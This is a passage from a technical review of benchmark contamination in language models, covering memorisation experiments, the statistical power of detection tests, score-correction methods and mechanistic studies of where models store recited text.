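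These results seem to conflict with the strong effects in other experiments. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain both by the "dose", the share of training tokens that comes from the benchmark. A model memorises a test set if it has enough weights to store it and if doing so lowers the training loss enough to matter. Ten copies of a benchmark make up a noticeable part of the loss in a small corpus but a negligible part in one a hundred times larger, where training uses the model's capacity for other text.

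The MATH experiments fit this account. When the researchers kept the number of copies fixed and trained for up to 16 times longer on new text, the loss on MATH fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones. However, the dose doesn't reflect when in training the exposure happened, or whether the test is multiple choice or requires a written solution.

### What detectors find when the answer is known

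In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built pairs of larger models to study these factors together. The models have 1 or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text plus book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned each passage, biography and question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

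The 8-billion-weight models memorised items from fewer copies than the smaller ones did, and training on more text weakened memorisation for a given number of copies. A model given the extra items only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one given them only in the last quarter retained more than one given them throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found the strongest effect when copies were evenly spaced, but in both studies early exposure had the weakest lasting effect.

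With 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks, but results for so few copies are uncertain. According to a reanalysis in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), chance differences in difficulty between the groups of questions could be about as large as the effect of four copies.

The Hubble models are a much fairer test of detectors than WikiMIA, because random assignment decided which questions the model saw, whereas in WikiMIA dates revealed which texts the model had seen. The table shows how well three probability-based methods separated seen from unseen MMLU questions in the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ is a version of Min-K% that adjusts each token's score for how spread out the model's predictions were at that point.

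| Copies of each seen question | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Apart from the adjustment in Min-K%++, these are the same simple methods that did badly on Pythia. They work almost perfectly on questions whose exact text appeared 64 times in training, but hardly at all on a question that appeared once. This model had no post-training, and post-training can change both the detectors' results and the effect on scores.

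### Leaks that return after post-training

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pre-training of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens of text. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply when the questions appeared in training, then fell until they nearly matched those of the clean versions.

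The researchers then gave both versions the same clean post-training, using the benchmarks' separate training questions, and the lead came back. It was above 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4 points in one. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model would have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

With supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller lead on two benchmarks that had not leaked, HumanEval and GSMPlus (an altered version of GSM8K). Some of that lead may therefore be real skill gained from good practice questions.

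Gaps of this size are hard to measure. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so chance could produce a difference of almost 4 points between two models that score around 50%. The stated error margins also leave out the variation between training runs. No single gap is convincing, so the evidence is that most of the models moved in the same direction.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. When their models had been trained on more than ten copies of the MATH test set, fine-tuning on the separate MATH training set made the test's reference solutions less probable. But it usually lowered the models' loss on altered problems, so they seem to have learned some general mathematics while losing the memorised text. The two studies differ in how much contamination there was, when it happened and what they measured, and any of these could explain the different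 results.

Post-training also affects detection. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that reinforcement learning hid earlier contamination. Most detection methods also did little better than guessing when the researchers fine-tuned advanced reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions as the last training step. The models had become more confident on similar questions they had never seen, so the seen ones no longer stood out. Post-training can therefore restore the benefit of a leak and can hide the evidence of it, although these two studies used different models and neither showed both effects together.

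### LeakScale's tasks that skill cannot solve

On most benchmarks, a model can answer a leaked question correctly either by remembering it or by working it out. For LeakScale, published in September 2026, Singh wrote tasks that a model can solve only from memory. The tasks form 2,048 families, half in the database language SQLite and half in Python, and each family has several wordings.

Each task has one missing value, four candidates for it and an arbitrary identifying key. A typical task is to select the records whose value is at least some missing number, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the candidates. A private list assigns one of the four candidates to the task's key, and nothing in the task hints at which. After the model chooses, a fixed program inserts its choice into the code and runs the code on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if one candidate always gave the right output and each of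 the others failed at least a quarter of the checks.

Singh then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. For each model and programming language, adapter A learned the private values for a random half of the tasks and adapter B learned the values for the other half. The score effect is the average, over all tasks, of

accuracy with the adapter that saw the value − accuracy with the adapter that did not.

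This compares each task with itself, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Both adapters also received the same amount of training, so the effect can't come from fine-tuning in general. The exposure was intense, as each value appeared in two formats, with 32 repeats of each.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and effects in percentage points, based on 16 attempts at each version of each task. In the restructured version, Singh renamed the tables, columns or data fields.

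| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect, reworded task | Effect, restructured task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

The unexposed scores are almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing, which confirms that the values can't be worked out from the tasks. All twelve effects are clearly above zero, but the models remembered little. If a model either recalls a value or guesses, an effect of 10.66 points means it recalled about 14% of the values, and 3.22 points means about 4%.

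The effect sizes depend partly on Singh's settings. Singh applied the adapters at scales of 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened their influence on the model, and used an unusually high temperature of 1.8 for Gemma on SQLite. Each half of the tasks had only one adapter per model and language, so the margins of error don't include differences between training runs. The experiment is strong evidence that exposure can raise a score when skill plays no part, but 3 to 11 points is not an estimate of how much real leaks have inflated benchmark scores.

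The gains survived rewording partly because every version of Singh's tasks keeps the same key, so a model that has linked the key to the value can answer without using the rest of the text. Some real questions contain a similar cue, such as the name *Maren* in the ferry problem, but many don't.

### Whether the gain survives rewording

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, tested this on ordinary GSM8K questions. They fine-tuned four models from different families on the published wording of 100 questions, repeating the training four times for each model. Accuracy rose by 25 points on these questions compared with questions that had not leaked, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen.

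A tester who compares scores on the original and reworded questions would see only the remaining 6 points and miss about 76% of the inflation. The margin of error is wide, at 50% to 113%, but even at the lower end the tester would miss half of the inflation.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, by contrast, rewording the questions eliminated the whole gain. The Hubble models also showed little transfer. One version trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. On WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, changing the question format could push accuracy on seen items below accuracy on unseen ones.

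The experiments where gains survived rewording all planted the items by fine-tuning, while those where gains vanished planted them in pre-training. This might be because fine-tuning teaches the model to give an answer to a question, whereas pre-training scatters the text among billions of unrelated tokens. The models also differed in ability, which could also explain the results. A model with 344 million weights can't solve a competition problem however it is worded, so it can't answer once the wording no longer matches the text it memorised. None of these studies changed only the training stage, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

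### Adding known items so that scores can be corrected

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also insert test items into the training data of models they release, adding some a known number of times and keeping others out. Comparing the two groups shows how the model's probabilities differ between text it has seen and text it has not. The developer can then estimate how likely it is that the model has seen any other item, and adjust the score.

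The adjustment needs two estimates for each item: c, the probability that it was in the training data, and q, the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without having seen it. The first comes from a detector such as Min-K%++, calibrated on the spiked items. The second comes from how well another model does on the item. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item counts as

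c·q + (1 − c)·y.

Suppose the model answers the ferry question correctly, with c = 0.8 and q = 0.4. The item then adds 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 to the total instead of 1. A simpler method drops q and gives each answer a weight of 1 − c, so items the model has probably seen count for less.

The researchers tested both methods on the Hubble models, using the uncontaminated partner's score as the score each method should have recovered. They drew sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated. The table gives the typical error of the estimated score in percentage points. In the last two rows, the contaminated questions had appeared 64 or 256 times in training and were mostly easy or mostly hard.

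| Contaminated questions | No correction | Down-weighting only | Both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

Using both estimates works very well when the contaminated questions are a random selection. The first row is also reassuring about detectors, because although they can barely recognise a question that appeared once in training, one copy hardly changed this model's score.

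The correction is least accurate when contamination depends on difficulty. If the leaked questions are easy, and the model would have answered them correctly anyway, the correction introduces an 11-point error into a score that was almost right. If they are hard, the corrected score is still off by 15 points. People copy some questions far more than others, so real leaks are unlikely to be random, and a developer may not know whether the corrected score is too high or too low.

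Ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the detector, and passages from Wikipedia worked almost as well as questions from the benchmark being corrected. However, the tests covered only exact copies, so a reworded copy might raise the score without being detected. The other model used to estimate q may also have been trained on the benchmark. The calibration depends on what share of the spiked items was in the model's training data, and the share of the real benchmark that leaked is unknown.

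Only a model's developer can deliberately add test items to its training data. Wei and colleagues point to Apertus, an open model whose developers inserted marked text to study memorisation, as evidence that some developers are willing to do this. Outsiders would benefit most if developers published the list of added items, because anyone with access to the model's token probabilities could then check how well a detector works on that model.

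### How far the results apply to frontier models

The largest of these pre-training experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion. A corpus of that size would need about 140,000 copies of the MATH test set to reach the 2% share at which models began to recite it. A few stray copies early in pre-training are therefore unlikely to still affect a frontier model's score, because so much other text dilutes them.

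But larger models memorise from fewer copies and may also forget more slowly. OLMo-7B, with 5.9 times as many weights as OLMo-1B, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same benchmarks. Forgetting therefore depends on how much text follows the test items in training, relative to the model's size, and outsiders can't work this out when developers don't publish the number of weights.

Real contamination also tends to be more persistent than in these experiments. Copies of a popular benchmark and discussions of its answers appear across the web, so they may turn up throughout a model's training. Other test items arrive in post-training data, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did for Olmo 3, when little training remains to dilute their effect.

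The size of the gains will also differ. A tiny model that can't solve any competition problems can go from 0% to nearly 100% by memorising them. A frontier model that would score 95% without any exposure can gain at most 5 points, and a memorised hint may be enough to get those. The experiments with small models are therefore a reasonable guide to what makes contamination worse, such as more copies, later exposure and less other text, but they can't show how many points of a particular frontier model's score are due to memorisation. A developer could measure that directly by writing a new benchmark, adding a random half of it to the training data and comparing the model's scores on the two halves.

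## How much a negative result can show

Researchers who plant test items in a model's training data can count how many of those items a detection method misses. That miss rate applies to the model they trained, but a method that works on one model can fail on another. Zarzecki and colleagues tried three methods on 25 models, and the methods were right in only 60% of cases. To find the miss rate for a particular model, a tester needs items known to be in its training data and comparable items known not to be.

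### Finding items of known status

An outsider testing a closed frontier model has no list of the model's training items. Questions written after the training cutoff are certainly unseen, but they work as controls only if they match the benchmark. Braun sets a strict standard for matching, under which someone who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing whether it came from the benchmark or the controls. GSM1k comes close to meeting it for GSM8K, but most benchmarks have no such counterpart.

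Even with matching items that the model had not seen, a tester could measure only the false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) describes a sound way to measure it. An author picks one text at random from a set of equivalent texts, publishes it and keeps the others private. The author can then rank the published text against the private ones, as Cooper and colleagues rank a suspect item against its controls. No similar method gives the miss rate, which depends on how strongly the model memorised what it saw.

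Developers can search their training data for benchmark questions, but word matching can't reliably show that a question is absent, because it misses paraphrases and translations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open-source models, acknowledges this limit of its search for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many rewritten items such filters miss by rebuilding several developers' filters and running them on the semantic duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data. Their version of Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP ones. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. A developer who relied on these filters to choose "unseen" controls could easily include items that the model had seen with different wording.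 The suspect items would then differ less from the controls, and the test would miss more of them.

The tester could instead borrow a miss rate from a research model, but it will probably be too low. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, post-trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on more than 2.5 million examples, keeping a random selection of items out of each stage. The best of 13 detection methods, Min-K%++, had an average AUC of 0.558. It averaged 0.66 on items from supervised fine-tuning, but 0.50 on items from reinforcement learning, which is no better than guessing. Detection generally got worse as the amount of training data increased, so a method that does well after a small training run may fail after a realistic one.

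OpenAI's report on GPT-4 put contamination of DROP and HumanEval at roughly 21–25%, which gave outsiders a partial way to check detection tests on a closed model. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, ran three tests on GPT-4 that need only text output. They concluded that none detected the contamination of DROP, and only one hinted at it for HumanEval. In that test, GPT-4 had to pick which of four items came next in the benchmark file, and it was right 36% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Their completion test used only ten items from each dataset, of which the model had probably seen about two, so its failure is weak evidence against completion tests in general.

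### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a test catches 30% of contaminated cases and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and the tester starts out thinking that contamination is as likely as not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of contamination after a negative result is

P(contaminated | negative) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)],

where π is the probability before the test, s is the power and f is the false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 such cases, 500 are contaminated and the test misses 350 of them. It also correctly clears 475 of the 500 clean ones. Of the 825 negative results, 350 are therefore wrong, or 42%. The test has lowered the probability of contamination only from 50% to 42%, whereas a positive result would have raised it to 86%.

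The table gives the probability of contamination after a negative result for other values, all with a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Power | 10% before the test | 50% before | 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 49% | 90% |
| 30% | 8% | 42% | 87% |
| 60% | 4% | 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 49% |

For a famous benchmark that has been online for years, the last column is probably the most realistic. In that case, even a clean result from a test with 90% power would leave contamination about as likely as not.

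The bottom row shows that a negative result from a powerful test could make contamination quite unlikely, provided it wasn't very likely to begin with. Angulo and colleagues argue that detection can establish that something is wrong but can never rule problems out, which is true if ruling them out requires certainty. In practice, testers rarely know which row their test belongs in.

### The smallest share a test can detect

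Power also depends on how much of the benchmark the model has seen. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, analyse a benchmark of which the model has seen an unknown share, α. Testing an item gives some result, such as a loss or a completion. Results for unseen items follow one probability distribution, P₀, and results for seen items follow another, P₁. Results for the benchmark as a whole follow a mixture of the two:

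Q = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁.

The tester has to tell Q apart from P₀. How hard this is depends on α, on the number of items m, and on how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items. Shihab and colleagues call this difference behavioural separability, ρ, and define it by

ρ² = the average of (P₁/P₀ − 1)² over unseen items.

Suppose a model completes 4% of unseen ferry problems and 20% of seen ones. It is then 5 times as likely to complete a seen problem as an unseen one, and 0.83 times as likely to fail. This gives ρ² = 0.04 × (5 − 1)² + 0.96 × (0.83 − 1)² ≈ 0.67, so ρ is about 0.82.

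If the model completed 4% of both kinds of item, ρ would be zero and Q would be identical to P₀ for any α. A test that flags 5% of clean models would then also flag 5% of fully contaminated ones, however many items the tester used. The same problem arises when a completion test is used on the weaker ferry model, which has memorised the answer but not the question.

When ρ is above zero, there is still a ceiling on the power of any test with false-positive rate τ:

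power ≤ τ + ½√[(1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1].

If a model has seen 10 of 500 items and ρ is 0.5, no analysis of its results with a 5% false-positive rate could detect the leak more than about 16% of the time. This ceiling doesn't apply when seen items cause behaviour that never occurs with unseen ones. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this when it described a Django bug fix from the task's identifier alone, and one such case is enough to show exposure.

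Most tests give each item a single score. Their power then depends on the score's efficacy,

e = |average score of seen items − average score of unseen items| / standard deviation of unseen items' scores,

which can't exceed ρ. If the model has seen a share α of the items, the benchmark's average score shifts by αe standard deviations. The average of m unseen items varies by chance with a standard deviation 1/√m as large as that of a single item. For a 5% false-positive rate, the tester flags the benchmark only if its average is at least 1.645 of these smaller units above the unseen average. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true shift must be about 0.84 units larger still. The smallest share the test can detect with 80% power is therefore

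α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m).

A dash in the table means that the test falls short of 80% power even if the model has seen every item.

| Efficacy e | 30 items | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | – | – | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | – | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 45% | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified each have 500 items. With e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share of such a benchmark is 22%, or about 111 items. If the model had seen only 50 of the 500 items, the test's power would be 30%, as in the Bayes example. With e = 0.1, the test would miss even complete contamination more than a quarter of the time. For an AIME contest with 30 problems and e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share is 91%.

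The *WildTrace* results give a rough idea of realistic values of e. If scores on seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.66 corresponds to an e of nearly 0.6, and an AUC of 0.50 to an e of zero. By this estimate, Min-K%++ could detect exposure to about a fifth of a 500-item benchmark in supervised fine-tuning, but no benchmark would be large enough for it to detect exposure in reinforcement learning.

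These figures assume that the tester knows the average score on unseen items exactly. If the tester estimates it from n₀ controls, m in the formula becomes 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). With 500 suspect items and 60 controls, as Anand had, this is only about 54. At e = 0.5, the smallest detectable share then rises from 22% to 68%. Adding suspect items would hardly help, because most of the error now comes from the controls.

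### Different leaks, different power

Efficacy also depends on the form in which the items leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on four copies of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and compared its loss with that of a matching model trained without the questions. They repeated this with several forms of the questions. The last column applies the formula to a 500-item benchmark, treating the shift in loss as e.

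| What the model trained on | Shift in loss (standard deviations) | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | 11% |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 16% |
| Text with the words shuffled | 0.44 | 25% |
| Answers only | −0.01 | not detectable |

The comparison is rough because the researchers could produce acceptable paraphrases for only 138 of the 200 questions. But a tester who measures a test's power with exact copies will probably overestimate its power to detect other kinds of leak, and the test may have no power to detect leaked answers.

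The theory also assumes that training on some items doesn't change how the model behaves on the rest, but this assumption can fail. Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on several benchmarks, including half of ARC's training questions but none of its test questions. The model's Min-K% figure, for which values closer to zero suggest exposure, fell from 7.72 to 5.94 on the training questions and from 7.72 to 5.99 on the test questions. A tester who used the test questions as unseen controls would have found almost no difference between the two sets, although the model had trained on half of the training questions.

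### Checking the formula

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on 12 combinations of a small model and a text source, either Wikipedia or news articles. For each combination, they split 1,400 passages randomly in half and trained the model on one half. They then measured e on some of the passages and used the formula to calculate how many passages a tester would need to detect a 20% share with 80% power.

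Nine of the combinations were valid: a classifier given only the text could not tell the two halves apart, and the other checks found no problem. The formula failed in all nine. It gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 passages, at which the actual power was between 1% and 74%. Typically, it gave about 60% of the number of passages needed.

In a related set of experiments, e changed little between the passages used to measure it and those used to test it. The researchers therefore suspect that the formula's normal approximation is inaccurate with so few items, although they haven't isolated the cause. So the 91% figure for a 30-item contest is probably too optimistic, but the approximation should be better with 500 items. In an earlier round, one calculation called for 190 passages, and the power was 99%.

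A simulation replaced the formula. It builds many mock benchmarks from passages already known to be seen or unseen in training, 20% of them seen, and runs the real statistical test on each. It increases the number of passages until the test reaches 80% power with some margin, then confirms that number on separate passages. This gave a number for eight of the nine combinations. Those numbers achieved 79–92% power but were up to twice as large as necessary. For the ninth combination, where the formula had called for 22 passages and achieved 1% power, the simulation never reached the target, so it gave no number.

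None of the models in this check had more than 410 million weights. The simulation also requires some items known to have been in the model's training data and others known not to have been, so an outsider can't run it on a closed model.

Shihab and colleagues also derived a guaranteed lower bound on the share of items the model has seen, but it was too weak to use. With 512 suspect items, the bound was zero every time, even when the model had seen some of them. Certifying a share of 10–20% would take between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. Even a stronger lower bound couldn't show that a model had seen few or none of the items, because that requires an upper bound.

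### Several negative results

Several weak tests can give stronger evidence than one, depending on how independent they are. Suppose five tests each have 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and the probability of contamination is 50% before testing. Five negative results lower that probability to 18% if the tests are independent, but only to 42%, the same as after one negative result, if the tests always agree.

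Doctors face the same problem when they combine tests for an infection. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, consider a rapid COVID-19 test that detects 70% of infections and a laboratory test that detects 90%. If the tests are independent, together they detect

1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.9) = 97%.

If the rapid test and the laboratory test tend to miss the same patients, the laboratory test detects less than 90% of the infections that the rapid test missed. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, which studies tests for animal diseases, points out that tests based on similar principles tend to agree when they are wrong.

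Contamination tests can fail for the same reasons, so a second negative result may add little. Completion tests, Min-K% and the ordering test all rely on the original wording, so all three can miss training on paraphrased questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that reinforcement learning can also weaken several detectors at once. Suppose the probability of contamination is 42% after one negative result, and a second test detects only 10% of the contaminated cases that the first one missed while flagging 5% of clean ones. A second negative result then lowers the probability only to 41%.

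Samuel and colleagues compared the results of five detection methods across models and datasets and found that the strongest rank correlation was 0.32. Several negatives are more convincing when the methods are nearly independent, but only if the methods can detect contamination, and correlations this low may just mean that they mostly produce noise. If five independent tests each flag 5% of models, whether clean or contaminated, five negatives provide no evidence that a model is clean.

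Tests that look for different traces are more useful together. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that different membership tests tend to identify different members, so counting an item as seen if any test flags it catches more of them, but also combines the tests' false positives. To limit these, the paper runs several versions of each test and accepts that test's flag only if all its versions agree. For a benchmark, a tester could combine a completion test with a comparison of scores on old and new questions, since the score comparison doesn't depend on recall of the wording.

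### What to report with a negative result

Anand recommends treating a negative result on a completion test as weak evidence and reporting the test's false-positive rate on matched questions from after the training cutoff. Ulurmak and Kurban also want auditors to record what kind of contamination they looked for, what access they had, which items they used to calibrate the test, and how long the benchmark had been public before the training cutoff. Shihab and colleagues add the efficacy, the number of items and the results of the validity checks. They consider a negative result uninterpretable without these.

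The report should also specify how the tester tried to extract memorised text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Pythia 12B had to complete a 50-token passage. With greedy decoding, it got the first 36 tokens right, then chose a wrong token that was slightly more probable than the correct one, and did not return to the correct text. With random sampling, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 14 attempts would reproduce this passage more than 90% of the time. A model that fails to recite an item in one attempt may therefore recite it within 14. Extra attempts also give the model more chances to guess an unseen ending, so the controls need the same number of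 attempts.

In an invented example of such a report, a tester gives a model the first 60% of each of 500 benchmark problems, has it try 14 times to complete each one, and counts the exact completions. The tester does the same with 250 new problems that a text-only classifier can't tell apart from the benchmark, and finds no significant difference at the 5% level. For a version of the model fine-tuned on four exact copies of other problems of the same kind, e is 0.5.

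By the formula, this test has 80% power only if the model has seen at least 39% of the benchmark. It would miss a leak of 100 problems about two times in three, and nobody has measured its power against paraphrases or leaked answers. The copy that provided e saw the problems at the very end of its training, when they are easiest to detect, so the real power is probably lower. An outsider testing a closed model could usually report everything here except e, and without e no one can tell how large a leak the test would have missed.

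## What is known about how models store and recall training text

A tester who knew how a model stores and retrieves a memorised item could look for the memory itself, instead of estimating how often behavioural tests would miss it. For the ferry question, the tester would need to know where the weights store the link between *Maren* and 11:10, which words in the prompt trigger it, and how it leads to the answer. The tester would also need to distinguish this process from the one the model uses to divide 27 by 18. Researchers have found parts of such an explanation in models with up to 13 billion weights.

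### The parts of the network

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, about 30 of them in a model with 7 billion weights. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to that list. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as

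h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾,

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is a token's list after layer l, and a⁽ˡ⁾ and m⁽ˡ⁾ are the contributions of the layer's two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "arrive" can take in the departure time. It has several heads that work in parallel. The other module, the MLP, works on each token separately. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the list and adds something in return. The running total h is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into probabilities for the next token.

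A model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations, the values it computes, change with every prompt. A memory has to be stored in the weights but can affect an answer only through the activations. A circuit is a set of attention heads, MLPs and connections that together perform a particular task. To find one, researchers disable part of the network (ablation) or replace its activations with those from another run (activation patching), then check whether the behaviour changes. If recall stops, that part was necessary for recall, but it may only help retrieve a memory stored elsewhere.

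### Kinds of recited text

Reciting a passage may involve more than one process. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They divided these passages into three groups:

- **Recitation:** the training data contains at least six copies, as with software licences and Bible verses.
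- **Reconstruction:** the passage repeats itself or counts upwards, so a model could continue it without having seen it.
- **Recollection:** the passage has few copies and no such pattern.

Recollection accounted for 4.5% of the memorised passages in a model with 70 million weights and 11.3% in one with 12 billion. If this trend continues, larger models will be more likely to retain a benchmark question that only one or two websites copied.

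Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that recollection is a separate process. They trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into these three groups and a fourth for passages the model had not memorised. The networks saw only the attention patterns of Pythia models. If each group involved a different process in the attention modules, the patterns should have been easy to tell apart. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, the worst-recognised group scored 65%. With a simpler division into guessed, recalled and non-memorised passages, the worst group scored 89%. Three groups are easier to separate than four, but the simpler division still scored higher after they corrected for this. They suspect that many rare passages are near-copies of common ones. Because their method uses only attention patterns, it can't detect differences in the MLPs.

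### Where the memories sit

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed 128 passages through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Half were passages that the finished model could recite. At many points in training, they simulated one more training step and calculated how much each training text would lower the loss on a passage:

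fall in loss = ‖Φ‖ ‖u‖ cos(Φ, u).

Here u is the change in the weights from the training text, Φ measures how strongly the passage's loss responds to each weight, and the cosine measures how well the two line up. In the billion-weight model, the cosine between a passage and its own training update was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with many copies, about 0.25 for memorised passages with few copies, and 0.18 for the rest. Training on other text tended to undo the memory of passages with many copies but had little effect on memorised passages with few copies. This may be why the first group needed so many copies, since each new copy repaired some of the damage.

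The effects were strongest in the lower layers. The researchers then ranked the weights by how much they had helped the model learn the memorised passages, and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In the billion-weight model, zeroing just 0.002% of the weights stopped it reciting these passages, with little change in its loss on other text. In models of up to a billion weights, disabling a single attention head had the same effect.

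One attention head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages. It more probably performs a step that the model needs to recall any of them. Eichin and colleagues tested the ablation only on the passages they had used to choose which weights to ablate, and they don't know how it affects the model's other abilities.

### Removing memorised text through curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the AI research company Goodfire (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a general sign of memorisation that doesn't depend on a list of passages. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

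For a single memorised text, the loss curves very sharply in some directions, because even a slight change to the relevant weights breaks exact recall. But each text has its own sharp directions, so they nearly disappear when the loss is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction matters only for reciting the *Maren* page, with a curvature of 500 for that page and zero for 999 other texts. Its average curvature is 0.5. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 5 for every text, and so an average of 5. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature would then remove the model's ability to recite the page without affecting its grammar.

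The edit has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through the model. For each weight matrix W to be edited, record the inputs a and the gradients g, which show how the loss responds to the matrix's outputs.
2. Average these into two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Together they approximate the average curvature, a method known as K-FAC.
3. Find the main directions vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, with strengths μⱼ and λᵢ. Each pair picks out one component of W, of size Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ and curvature λᵢμⱼ.
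4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest. The new matrix is the sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over the components kept.

In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They still needed some passages known to be memorised to choose these settings. The table gives the percentage of memorised texts that the models reproduced exactly. The researchers did not use the historical quotes to choose the K-FAC settings or in the rival methods.

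| Model and text | Before | K-FAC edit | SVD | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 7B, historical quotes | 99.9 | 16.1 | 17.5 | 60.0 |
| 1B, training passages | 98.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1B, historical quotes | 98.5 | 27.7 | 39.6 | 57.0 |

BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off, and it works much less well on texts outside the list. SVD deletes the smallest components of a matrix without measuring curvature. It did almost as well as K-FAC on the 7B model, so the 7B results don't show that curvature is essential.

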